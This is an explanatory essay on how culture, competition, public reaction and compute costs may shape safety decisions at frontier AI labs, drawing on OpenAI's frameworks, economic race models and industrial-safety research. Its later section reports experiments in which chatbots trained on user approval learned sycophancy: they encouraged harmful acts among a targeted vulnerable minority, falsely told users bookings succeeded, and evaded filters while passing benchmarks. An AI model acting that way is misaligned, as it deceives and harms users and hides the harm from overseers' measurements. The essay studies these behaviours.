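# Do Company Culture, Product Pressure and Public Opinion Shape Safety Decisions at AI Companies?

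## The decisions, the companies and the question

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and other businesses build products on them. These companies make most of their own safety decisions. A safety decision is a choice about testing, model behaviour, access, release, staffing or written rules that changes the risk of harm. Rules in California and the European Union now require the companies to publish how they assess the most serious risks, but each company still decides whether its model is safe enough to sell.

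A company may have to decide whether to release an updated chatbot model that did well on automated tests and pleased the small group of users who tried it, when a few of its experienced testers think something about the model's manner is off but have no measurement to support this. OpenAI faced roughly this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and launched the update. The good test results might decide such a case, as might the launch date, the testers' low standing relative to product managers, the product's dependence on users enjoying it, or the need to tie up expensive chips for another round of tests. Or the company may have had no test for the flaw that bothered its testers, in which case none of those pressures need have mattered.

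### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned patterns from a large body of data, and train it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, one or more reward signals score each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may measure correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The company chooses the signals and decides how much each one counts.

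That weighting is a safety decision, even though it looks like an engineering one. A thumbs-up records that a response pleased the user, even if it didn't serve them well. A model that learns too much from thumbs-up data can become sycophantic, tending to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

Staff then test the finished candidate on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees also talk to it at length, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations probe for dangerous answers, and red teams inside and outside the company try to make frontier models misbehave. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of users who keep the old one. As of spring 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt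 mostly with harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its measures of deception and hallucination (confident falsehood) more to follow overall progress. The procedure had no set way to take testers' unease about tone into account.

The most capable models are also subject to a safety framework, a company's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the outcome. The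 framework counts a harm as severe only if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that flatters its users does far less harm than that, so the most formal part of the process would not catch it.

In 2023 OpenAI described a different arrangement, in which a Deployment Safety Board run jointly with Microsoft approved either company's deployment of models above a certain capability. GPT-4 was the first release subject to the board's approval.

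When a company launches a major model, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. By then the company may have been using the model internally for some time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. It assigns containment to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against misuse to external deployment.

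### Six kinds of decision

The length of testing is the easiest of these decisions to picture. The *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes quick automated evaluations from "deep dives", which can include outside experts and laboratory studies, and cites the faster pace of releases as the reason for the automated kind. In the same month The Decoder, a technology news site, noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The two accounts are compatible, since automation can make a test faster without making it worse, but a company can also describe a cut in testing as automation.

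Companies also choose how a model behaves. OpenAI sets out its intentions in a public document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. A model's actual behaviour comes from its training, so it can differ from what the document prescribes. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company conceded its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

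Labs also decide who can use a model. They can open it to everyone, sell it only to businesses, or restrict it to people they have vetted, and OpenAI's framework lists such vetting among its possible safeguards. Labs decide separately whether to release a model at all. In November 2026, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying reporting by Axios, described staff at OpenAI and Anthropic debating whether to keep future models inside the labs. OpenAI had already postponed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra that same month.

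Safety work also needs people and chips, which somebody has to allocate. The monitoring that OpenAI extended in August 2026 adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company could otherwise use that capacity for research or for customers.

The last kind of decision is the wording of the safety framework itself, which loosens or tightens all the others. OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets the company adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable ones, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the competitor. A rival's conduct can therefore affect what OpenAI's own rules require. Fortune (2025) described the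 change more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and that experts were split over the revisions. Frameworks can also commit a company to stop. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes conditions for halting development in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Four suspected influences

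Company culture could affect safety decisions by determining whose objections count. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the lessons of engineering disasters to AI, says culture doesn't perform safety actions but makes them legitimate, as when a junior pilot feels entitled to override a senior one. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, written three weeks after he left the company in 2025, a former engineer describes OpenAI as strongly bottom-up. He says teams make their own decisions and small groups start projects without asking permission. He also calls the company meritocratic because influence depends more on having good ideas and carrying them out than on political skill.

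A bottom-up culture may be good for safety, but it gives freedom to product teams as well as testers. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with AI ethics staff, found that when their work conflicted with a product team's goals, the product team made the final call, sometimes without consulting them. People in a meritocracy may also discount a worry that nobody can yet demonstrate.

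Customers are the second possible influence on safety decisions. Most labs sell to both individuals and businesses, in differing proportions, and what a company sells affects what it measures. The same engineer recalls that OpenAI measured everything in "pro subs", meaning paid individual subscriptions, even for a programming tool. If a team judges a new model by engagement metrics, such as how many users return each day, it can use them to decide an A/B test, and they can later become part of the reward signals. Business customers can create a different pressure, because a client who pays for finished work may prefer a model that completes the task to one that stops and asks.

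Public reaction can affect decisions after a launch, by forcing a reversal, or before it, when staff anticipate complaints. According to the engineer, OpenAI pays close attention to Twitter, and somebody there will probably read and consider any viral post about the company. If so, the company would respond faster to harms that users can see and screenshot than to harms nobody notices.

Computing cost is harder to interpret because it can push in opposite directions. Tests and monitoring use computing power, which is a reason to do less of them. But a large model is also expensive to run for millions of people, which is a reason to withhold it. From outside, a company that cannot afford to serve a model may look like it is being careful. The sums are large enough to matter. The engineer writes that one niche feature of the programming tool cost as much in graphics processors as the entire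 infrastructure of Segment, the software company where he previously worked.

These influences also affect one another. A consumer product makes a company visible, visibility brings scrutiny, and the engineer blames scrutiny for OpenAI's secrecy. A decision credited to "culture" may therefore be an indirect effect of the customer base.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about all this often slide between three claims:

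1. A pressure existed.
2. The people who made the decision felt it.
3. Without it, they would have decided differently.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies face pressure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes intense commercial competition among a handful of labs, as well as rivalry between the United States and China. But this competition is constant, even when a lab postpones a release, so it doesn't by itself explain any particular decision.

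*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The email is good evidence that one executive felt pressure to move quickly, but it does not show that Microsoft skipped any particular test as a result.

The claim about a different outcome matters most to anyone who wants to change how labs behave, and it requires a comparison with something that never happened. In the chatbot case, suppose an email showed that the head of product had insisted on launching by Thursday. If the company would have overruled its testers on any date, because it trusted user ratings over hunches, then the deadline changed nothing and the review procedure needs fixing.

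Conversely, pressure can determine a decision even when nobody involved feels it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another interview study, found that promotions at technology companies depended on meeting launch deadlines and improving metrics, while careful ethics work could stall a product. Employees who have spent years under such incentives may never propose a slow safety test. The release meeting is then calm, and the minutes record no conflict. The absence of felt pressure is therefore weak evidence that pressure had no effect.

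### Why the causal claim is hard to prove

There are only a few frontier labs, and they differ in age, funding, leadership and products all at once, so no statistical method can separate these four influences. Researchers can instead compare cases, as *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) does with OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. In its Microsoft case, the company had a formal review process before the recent boom but remained exposed to pressure for rapid deployment. This is evidence against the idea that mature procedures make a company immune to such pressure, but it doesn't show what Microsoft would have done in a calmer market.

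*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about decisions to use a model internally than about public releases. Published frameworks can leave out important details too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework only 25% for reporting its governance structure, because it describes the stages of a decision but gives too little detail about which bodies take part. Employees know more, but some of those interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* hesitated to be recorded or quoted. Even the executives who approve a launch may lack information if safety researchers' concerns never reach them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine a lab's safety culture as well as its written policies, which would help with this problem.

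Several causes also tend to occur together. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safety practices after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after OpenAI concluded that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Public scrutiny was rising at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company can know what it would have done without the breach.

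The people who report the motives usually have a stake in them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model and stressed that no security incident had prompted it. OpenAI said that its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports both statements. Either could be entirely true, but each makes the company look good, and OpenAI's supports a policy it wants. Critics have interests too, particularly former employees who left after a dispute.

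The available evidence is incomplete and comes from several kinds of sources. Economic models and the history of other industries indicate which pressures to expect. Experiments can show that training on user approval makes a model more flattering, but not why a company chose to train it that way. Employees' accounts, sworn testimony and internal documents provide evidence of what decision-makers knew and felt. Reconstructions of individual decisions, comparisons between companies and decisions that cost a lab money come closest to showing what companies would have done without those pressures. OpenAI is far better documented than its rivals, and most of the insiders who speak openly have already left their companies.

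## What economic models and other industries lead one to expect

A lab that spends an extra month testing a model gives its rivals an extra month to launch first. Whether it can afford the delay depends on how much business goes to the first company to launch and how much a failure would cost the company that caused it. Economists have modeled both, and there is accident data from older industries, where managers have long faced a similar trade-off.

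### A race in which precautions cost the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be powerful enough to make finishing first very valuable. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

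The danger depends on the number of teams, their enmity (how much each team minds a rival's success) and the maximum capability a team can have. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the maximum capability is high, skill determines who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams have chosen safety level s and one cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more to that team than losing to a rival. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The teams stop cutting where these effects balance, at s = µ/(e × n), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

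With two bitterly opposed teams (e = 1) and µ = 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If there are only two teams and they mind each other's success half as much (e = 0.5), the risk falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information raises the risk. The two opposed teams face a 50% risk when they know nothing about anyone's capability, and 67% when each knows its own or when everyone's is public. In the public case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to full safety, so a leader takes every precaution only if it is far enough ahead. Labs publish benchmark scores when they launch models, so they are probably closer to this case than to the one where teams know nothing. Extra competitors usually raise the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill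 matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

Much of this follows from the assumption that every precaution slows development. The economic model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes the race ends when somebody wins. But frontier labs keep selling new AI models to customers who can switch to competitors.

### When customers and courts reward safety

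In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield start from the ordinary economics of product safety. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy something else. The seller loses reputation, may have to pay damages and may bring regulation on its whole industry. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, it has selfish reasons to test carefully. In a well-functioning market with perfect information, companies would spend the socially optimal amount on safety.

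AI companies have the same incentives, but Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model any more than they can judge the safety of aviation software. The company may not know either, and if it is overconfident, it will spend too little on safety even when it would bear the full cost of a failure. Some of the harm falls on people who didn't buy the product, such as a defendant misjudged by a court's risk-scoring tool. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that nobody can hold any one company responsible.

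Liability law also deters the largest harms less well, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once damages exceed its assets, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) includes this among the distortions that weaken liability law. For frontier AI, Trout adds a race for market share, overconfidence in a young industry, and a shared reputation, meaning that one lab's disaster would also damage its competitors. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the argument about limited assets is standard economics.

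Competition on speed need not produce poor testing. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They also concede that being first may be worth less than people assume. A company that enters later can build on the leader's research and learn from how the market responds, and some studies find that late movers more often do better than first movers.

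### One inequality, with invented numbers

A small example with invented numbers makes these arguments easier to compare. Two labs share a market worth 100, and each chooses short or long testing before a launch. If they choose the same, each gets 50. If they choose differently, the faster lab gets 70 and the slower one gets 30. A model has a 10% chance of failing after short testing and a 2% chance after long testing, and a failure costs the lab F.

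A lab that tests briefly wins 20 more of the market, whatever its rival does. Its risk of failure also rises by 8 percentage points, which costs it 0.08F on average. Short testing therefore earns the lab more when 0.08F is less than 20, or when F is below 250. The table shows one lab's expected earnings at two values of F.

| This lab's testing | Rival's testing | F = 100 | F = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
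| Short | Short | 40 | 20 |
| Long | Short | 28 | 24 |
| Short | Long | 60 | 40 |
| Long | Long | 48 | 44 |

At F = 100, both labs choose short testing and earn 40 each, although each would earn 48 if both tested for longer. At F = 300, both choose long testing without an agreement.

Economists call the situation at F = 100 a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues argue that companies in such cases are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more from everyone's restraint, lose less by being the only careful one, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and fare worse when everyone cuts corners. Trust alone would not produce cooperation in this example, because a lab certain of its rival's restraint still earns more by cheating (60) than by reciprocating (48).

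Repeated competition helps more. A lab that cuts its testing gains 12 once, but if its rival then does the same, both earn 8 less on every later release. The prospect of that loss deters a lab only if its rival would find out about the cut. Outside enforcement can help too. Researchers generally consider the American nuclear industry's own inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs it with real sanctions.

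The inequality also has a place for each of the suspected influences on safety decisions:

- Buyers and the public change F. They can abandon the product, sue or demand new laws, but only over failures they notice. A lab's wealth caps F as well. If the whole company is worth 240, short testing always pays, however much damage a failure would do to everyone else.
- Rivalry changes the 20. If the faster lab gets only 60 of the market, its gain is 10 and the threshold falls from 250 to 125. If being first brings no advantage, any positive F is enough to make long testing pay.
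- Computing cost adds to the left side. If long testing costs an extra 4, short testing pays when 24 is greater than 0.08F, and the threshold rises to 300. A lab with an F of 280 would have tested for longer before, and now it won't.
- Culture decides whose estimate of the risk counts. Suppose the testers put the risk after short testing at 10%, while the head of product puts it at 4%. On the head of product's figure, the extra risk is only 2 percentage points and the threshold is 1,000. At F = 300 the lab tests for longer if it believes the testers, and not if it believes the head of product.

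Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen, since two honest people can disagree about a probability that neither has measured.

The extra testing cost of 4 changes the lab's decision at F = 280, but not at F = 100, where the lab was already testing briefly, or at F = 1,000, where it would still test for longer. Real labs don't know their own F. The example is also too simple in at least one way, because a lab's best choice never depends on what its rival does. The clause about competitors in OpenAI's framework suggests that real decisions sometimes depend on rivals.

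### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

If the inequality describes how real managers behave, accidents should rise when short-term targets become more valuable, and rise less where accidents are expensive. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested a similar prediction. Listed companies are under pressure to report profits that at least match stock analysts' forecasts. For example, eBay's shares once fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent.

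The study combined injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected between 2002 and 2011 with the finances of each workplace's parent company. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, this produced more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 firms. Because Caskey and Ozel could not observe pressure directly, they treated firms that met the forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents, as the ones most likely to have strained to meet it. They compared these firms with those that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably.

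The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees in firms that only just met their earnings target and 3.69 in the others. After controlling for other differences, the rate was 5% to 15% higher in the firms that only just met their target. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the difference at roughly 12%. Injuries in these firms rose with output per employee and with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. This is consistent with employees working faster or longer while the company spent less on keeping them safe.

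This is still a correlation. A sudden rush of orders could both lift a firm just over its forecast and exhaust its workers, without any manager thinking about analysts. The comparison group also includes firms that just missed their forecasts, whose managers were presumably under pressure too. But the link weakens in a pattern that a rush of orders would not obviously produce, which makes the causal reading more convincing. Among the firms that just made their target, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states where insurance against workers' injuries costs more. They were also lower at firms that depend on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In the terms of the example, these places have a higher F, or somebody who keeps reminding managers of it.

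Later studies support this. UCLA Anderson Review reports that injury rates were 10% higher at companies under pressure from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and that safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms took companies off the stock market. Another study found that workplaces headquarters staff could reach easily normally had fewer violations than others, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet earnings expectations. Attention from senior managers seems to help only if they are asking about safety.

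I expect some effect of this kind at AI companies, but we can't infer its size from other industries. A 12% rise in injuries is also modest, and most workplaces under pressure presumably had much the same safety record that year as they would have had otherwise.

### Safety climate and accidents

Because injury records do not measure culture, psychologists ask employees how they perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. They call these perceptions safety climate. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many earlier studies, compared personal factors, such as knowledge, motivation and personality, with features of the workplace. Knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with safe behaviour, but a group's shared safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. *How is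 safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several such meta-analyses and calls climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes.

It is less clear which causes which. Many studies measured climate after the injuries had happened, and employees who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably give their employer a worse score. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. At the level of the group or organisation, past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries. An earlier meta-analysis had found the reverse, but it mixed individual and group scores. Its correlations were 0.33 in size when researchers measured climate first and 0.22 when they measured it afterwards. Even a correlation of 0.33 leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in injuries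 unexplained.

Employees' belief that management is committed to safety predicted injuries more robustly than any other part of safety climate. Even in a bottom-up company, where teams have more freedom, senior people therefore still need to show that they will accept a delay. Surveys of AI company staff also call for some caution, because a low score after a public failure may be a result of that failure.

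### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known study of how competent people come to approve a dangerous launch, a question surveys can't answer. Challenger exploded in 1986 when a rubber seal failed in cold weather. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, a few engineers had repeatedly warned that launching below the rockets' designed temperature range raised the risk of failure, but pressures at both NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from determining the decision. Vaughan called the process behind the decision the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation accepts a degraded state as normal because nothing visibly bad has followed from it so far.

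The invented labs show why this is so easy. A lab that always tests briefly, with a 10% risk of failure at each launch, still has a 59% chance of five launches in a row without a failure. A careful lab with a 2% risk has a 90% chance. Five quiet launches are weak evidence that short testing is safe, but anyone who wants to launch a sixth time will see them as strong evidence. People come to underestimate the 0.08 in the inequality, even though the real risk hasn't changed.

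In a formal test, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. It responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model, which changed the estimate itself, whereas managers in the Challenger case overrode the estimate their engineers gave them. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

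*Unsafe at any AUC* also collects cases of what it calls permanent rush cultures. The US Navy lost the submarine USS Scorpion after cutting safety-critical work from an overhaul to return the ship to service sooner. At Chernobyl, operators delayed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could have power to meet end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the hazard this created. These histories show how pressure affects decisions, but not how often it does harm, because rushed work that ends safely is rarely written up. The injury data includes workplaces where nothing went wrong, so it is a better guide to frequency.

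Researchers use the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that manage dangerous technology unusually well. Their staff investigate small irregularities, share responsibility for spotting hazards, and make clear who decides. They examine failures to improve the system, without making individual blame the main remedy, and they value maintenance as well as novelty. Safety researchers disagree about how much these methods can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are a normal product of complex systems, and that added controls can make a system more complex. *Unsafe at any AUC* sides with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that a control helps if designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model.

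Critics inside an organisation can also have limited influence. In experiments on teams, an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality. A tester at an AI company is in a similar position if they are allowed to object but the company has never agreed to treat their objection as decisive.

### What carries over to software

*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that lessons from submarines and reactors can also apply to software companies. Its example is site reliability engineering, which companies such as Google use to keep online services running. The main tool is an error budget, the amount of failure a company decides in advance to tolerate. A promise of 99.9% availability, for instance, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a service has used up its budget, engineers can hold back new features until it is stable. Leaders can usually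 override them, but the culture discourages this and requires a written review afterwards.

Google's textbook on the method says that the budget removes the politics from negotiations between reliability engineers and product developers. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues, more believably, that the budget moves the politics earlier, to a point when leaders don't yet know which launch they will have to delay. So fast-moving software companies can delay launches to protect a safety margin, and they can give that power to engineers junior to the people who want to launch. The shortened testing reported at OpenAI therefore can't be excused as inherent in software.

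The reason for the commitment is harder to transfer to AI companies. An outage immediately loses an online service money and damages its reputation, everyone can see it, and engineers can measure it to the minute. In the inequality, F is large and the company bears nearly all of it. The method also accepts a planned amount of failure, which makes sense for downtime but not for a model that helps someone build a weapon. Where the harm falls on people outside the company, the same authors expect that the motive will have to come from regulation or outside pressure.

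Safety failures are also hard to count. Factory injuries have a legal definition and a reporting form, yet Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. Chatbot companies mostly decide for themselves what to record as a failure. Most software companies also keep poor records of why they changed a requirement, although they keep excellent records of the code. Investigators trying to reconstruct a launch meeting may therefore find nothing comparable to a flight data recorder.

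A software company can withdraw a bad update within hours, whereas an airline cannot undo a crash. Fast withdrawal limits the harm from some failures and makes shorter testing for them more defensible. But the company must first recognise the failure, and it may not do so when a sycophantic model pleases its users.

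## Experiments on training chatbots to please their users

A model trained on users' ratings learns whatever earns approval, including flattery, so a company can end up with a flattering chatbot even if no one there wanted one. Researchers have tested parts of this process, some by training models and others by studying how people react to them.

### How approval becomes a training target

Companies have ordinary reasons for training chatbots on their users' ratings. Doing so can improve the product, increase its use and adapt it to individual tastes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users supply ratings for free, whereas paid raters are expensive.

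An example with invented numbers shows how rewarding a chatbot for pleasing users can favor flattery. A user asks the chatbot about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If liking makes up 30% of the total reward and quality makes up the rest, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.81 to 0.76. If liking makes up 50%, the flattering answer does, 0.80 to 0.75. The rewards are equal at 40%, and an engineer who raises the weight past that point may only be trying to make the chatbot more pleasant.

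The quality signal may also miss flattery. If a flattering answer and a plain one both score 0.9 for quality, even a small weight on user approval makes the flattering one win. A company therefore needs a measure that penalises flattery as well as a sensible weight on approval. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI later concluded its April 2025 update had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

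Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already shown that language models tend to confirm their users' beliefs, and found some evidence that training on human preferences contributes to this. But a model might also pick up the habit from the text it is first trained on. Williams and colleagues considered it unclear how much each source contributed.

### Models that learn whom to please

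Williams and colleagues tested how far the effect would go if a developer trained a model directly on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and generated about 128,000 situations to open conversations. In these, users wanted therapy-like support or help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised a political question. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

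Harmful answers became common within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

These results are less surprising than they sound, because the researchers had built simulated users who rewarded such answers. It is more worrying that the model also learned to target a small minority. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%. The targeting persisted when the background information no longer described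 these users as gullible.

A company could easily miss this harm in its averages. If approval among the vulnerable 2% rises from 50% to 90% and stays the same among everyone else, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, which looks like a slight improvement. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the harm either, since the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original.

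Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the effect by mixing safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a company that used this remedy might think it had fixed the problem. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter often let these subtler answers through.

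The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, so the result isn't unique to Llama. But these were small models from 2024, and in the main experiments the researchers rewarded only approval. A lab that also rewards correctness and safety should see a weaker effect. The study also had no real users. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who used human raters and found that training on their judgements can lead models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect real users to be easier to manipulate than paid raters, because a chatbot usually has no information about the rater but may have a good deal about its user.

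### What real users prefer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, examined how people respond to flattery from chatbots. They first measured how common such flattery was in 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When given a separate set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a clear position.

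The downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek had the same tendency, so one company's plans for a consumer product can't be the only cause. The tendency also predates OpenAI's April 2025 update. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, each participant described a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants who received agreement with those who received disagreement.

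| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The second experiment was new in the journal version and largely replicated the first. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but flattery affected their judgement about equally in both cases. Labelling advice as AI-written would therefore probably offer little protection. Whether the tone was warm or neutral also made no significant difference to these judgements, so a company can't fix the problem just by making its chatbot sound less friendly.

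Participants also preferred the flattering replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they reported being 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. A company running an A/B test would see the flattering version win on both measures, but it wouldn't usually ask how the replies affected users' intentions to apologise. Users' comments might not reveal the problem either, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' preprint mentioned objectivity about equally often whether or not the chatbot agreed with them.

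The size of this preference is less certain. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Participants may have disliked the critical chatbot more than they liked the flattering one, and might have liked a tactful, candid chatbot nearly as much as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and report that people often read neutral replies as approval. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some participants who became more confident may have been right. They asked participants whether they would return to the chatbot, but did not observe whether they did.

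Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to use the products. Their experiments support the claim about users and show that approval and safety can conflict. But no developers took part, so the experiments don't show how often managers choose approval over safety. A manager who saw these results could still choose a less flattering model and accept lower ratings, either because flattery is bad for people or because users may eventually stop trusting a chatbot that always agrees with them.

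### A month with ChatGPT

A single conversation can't show how a chatbot affects people who use it every day. OpenAI became interested in those effects in 2024, when it gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice mode. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study it.

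In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, practical topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

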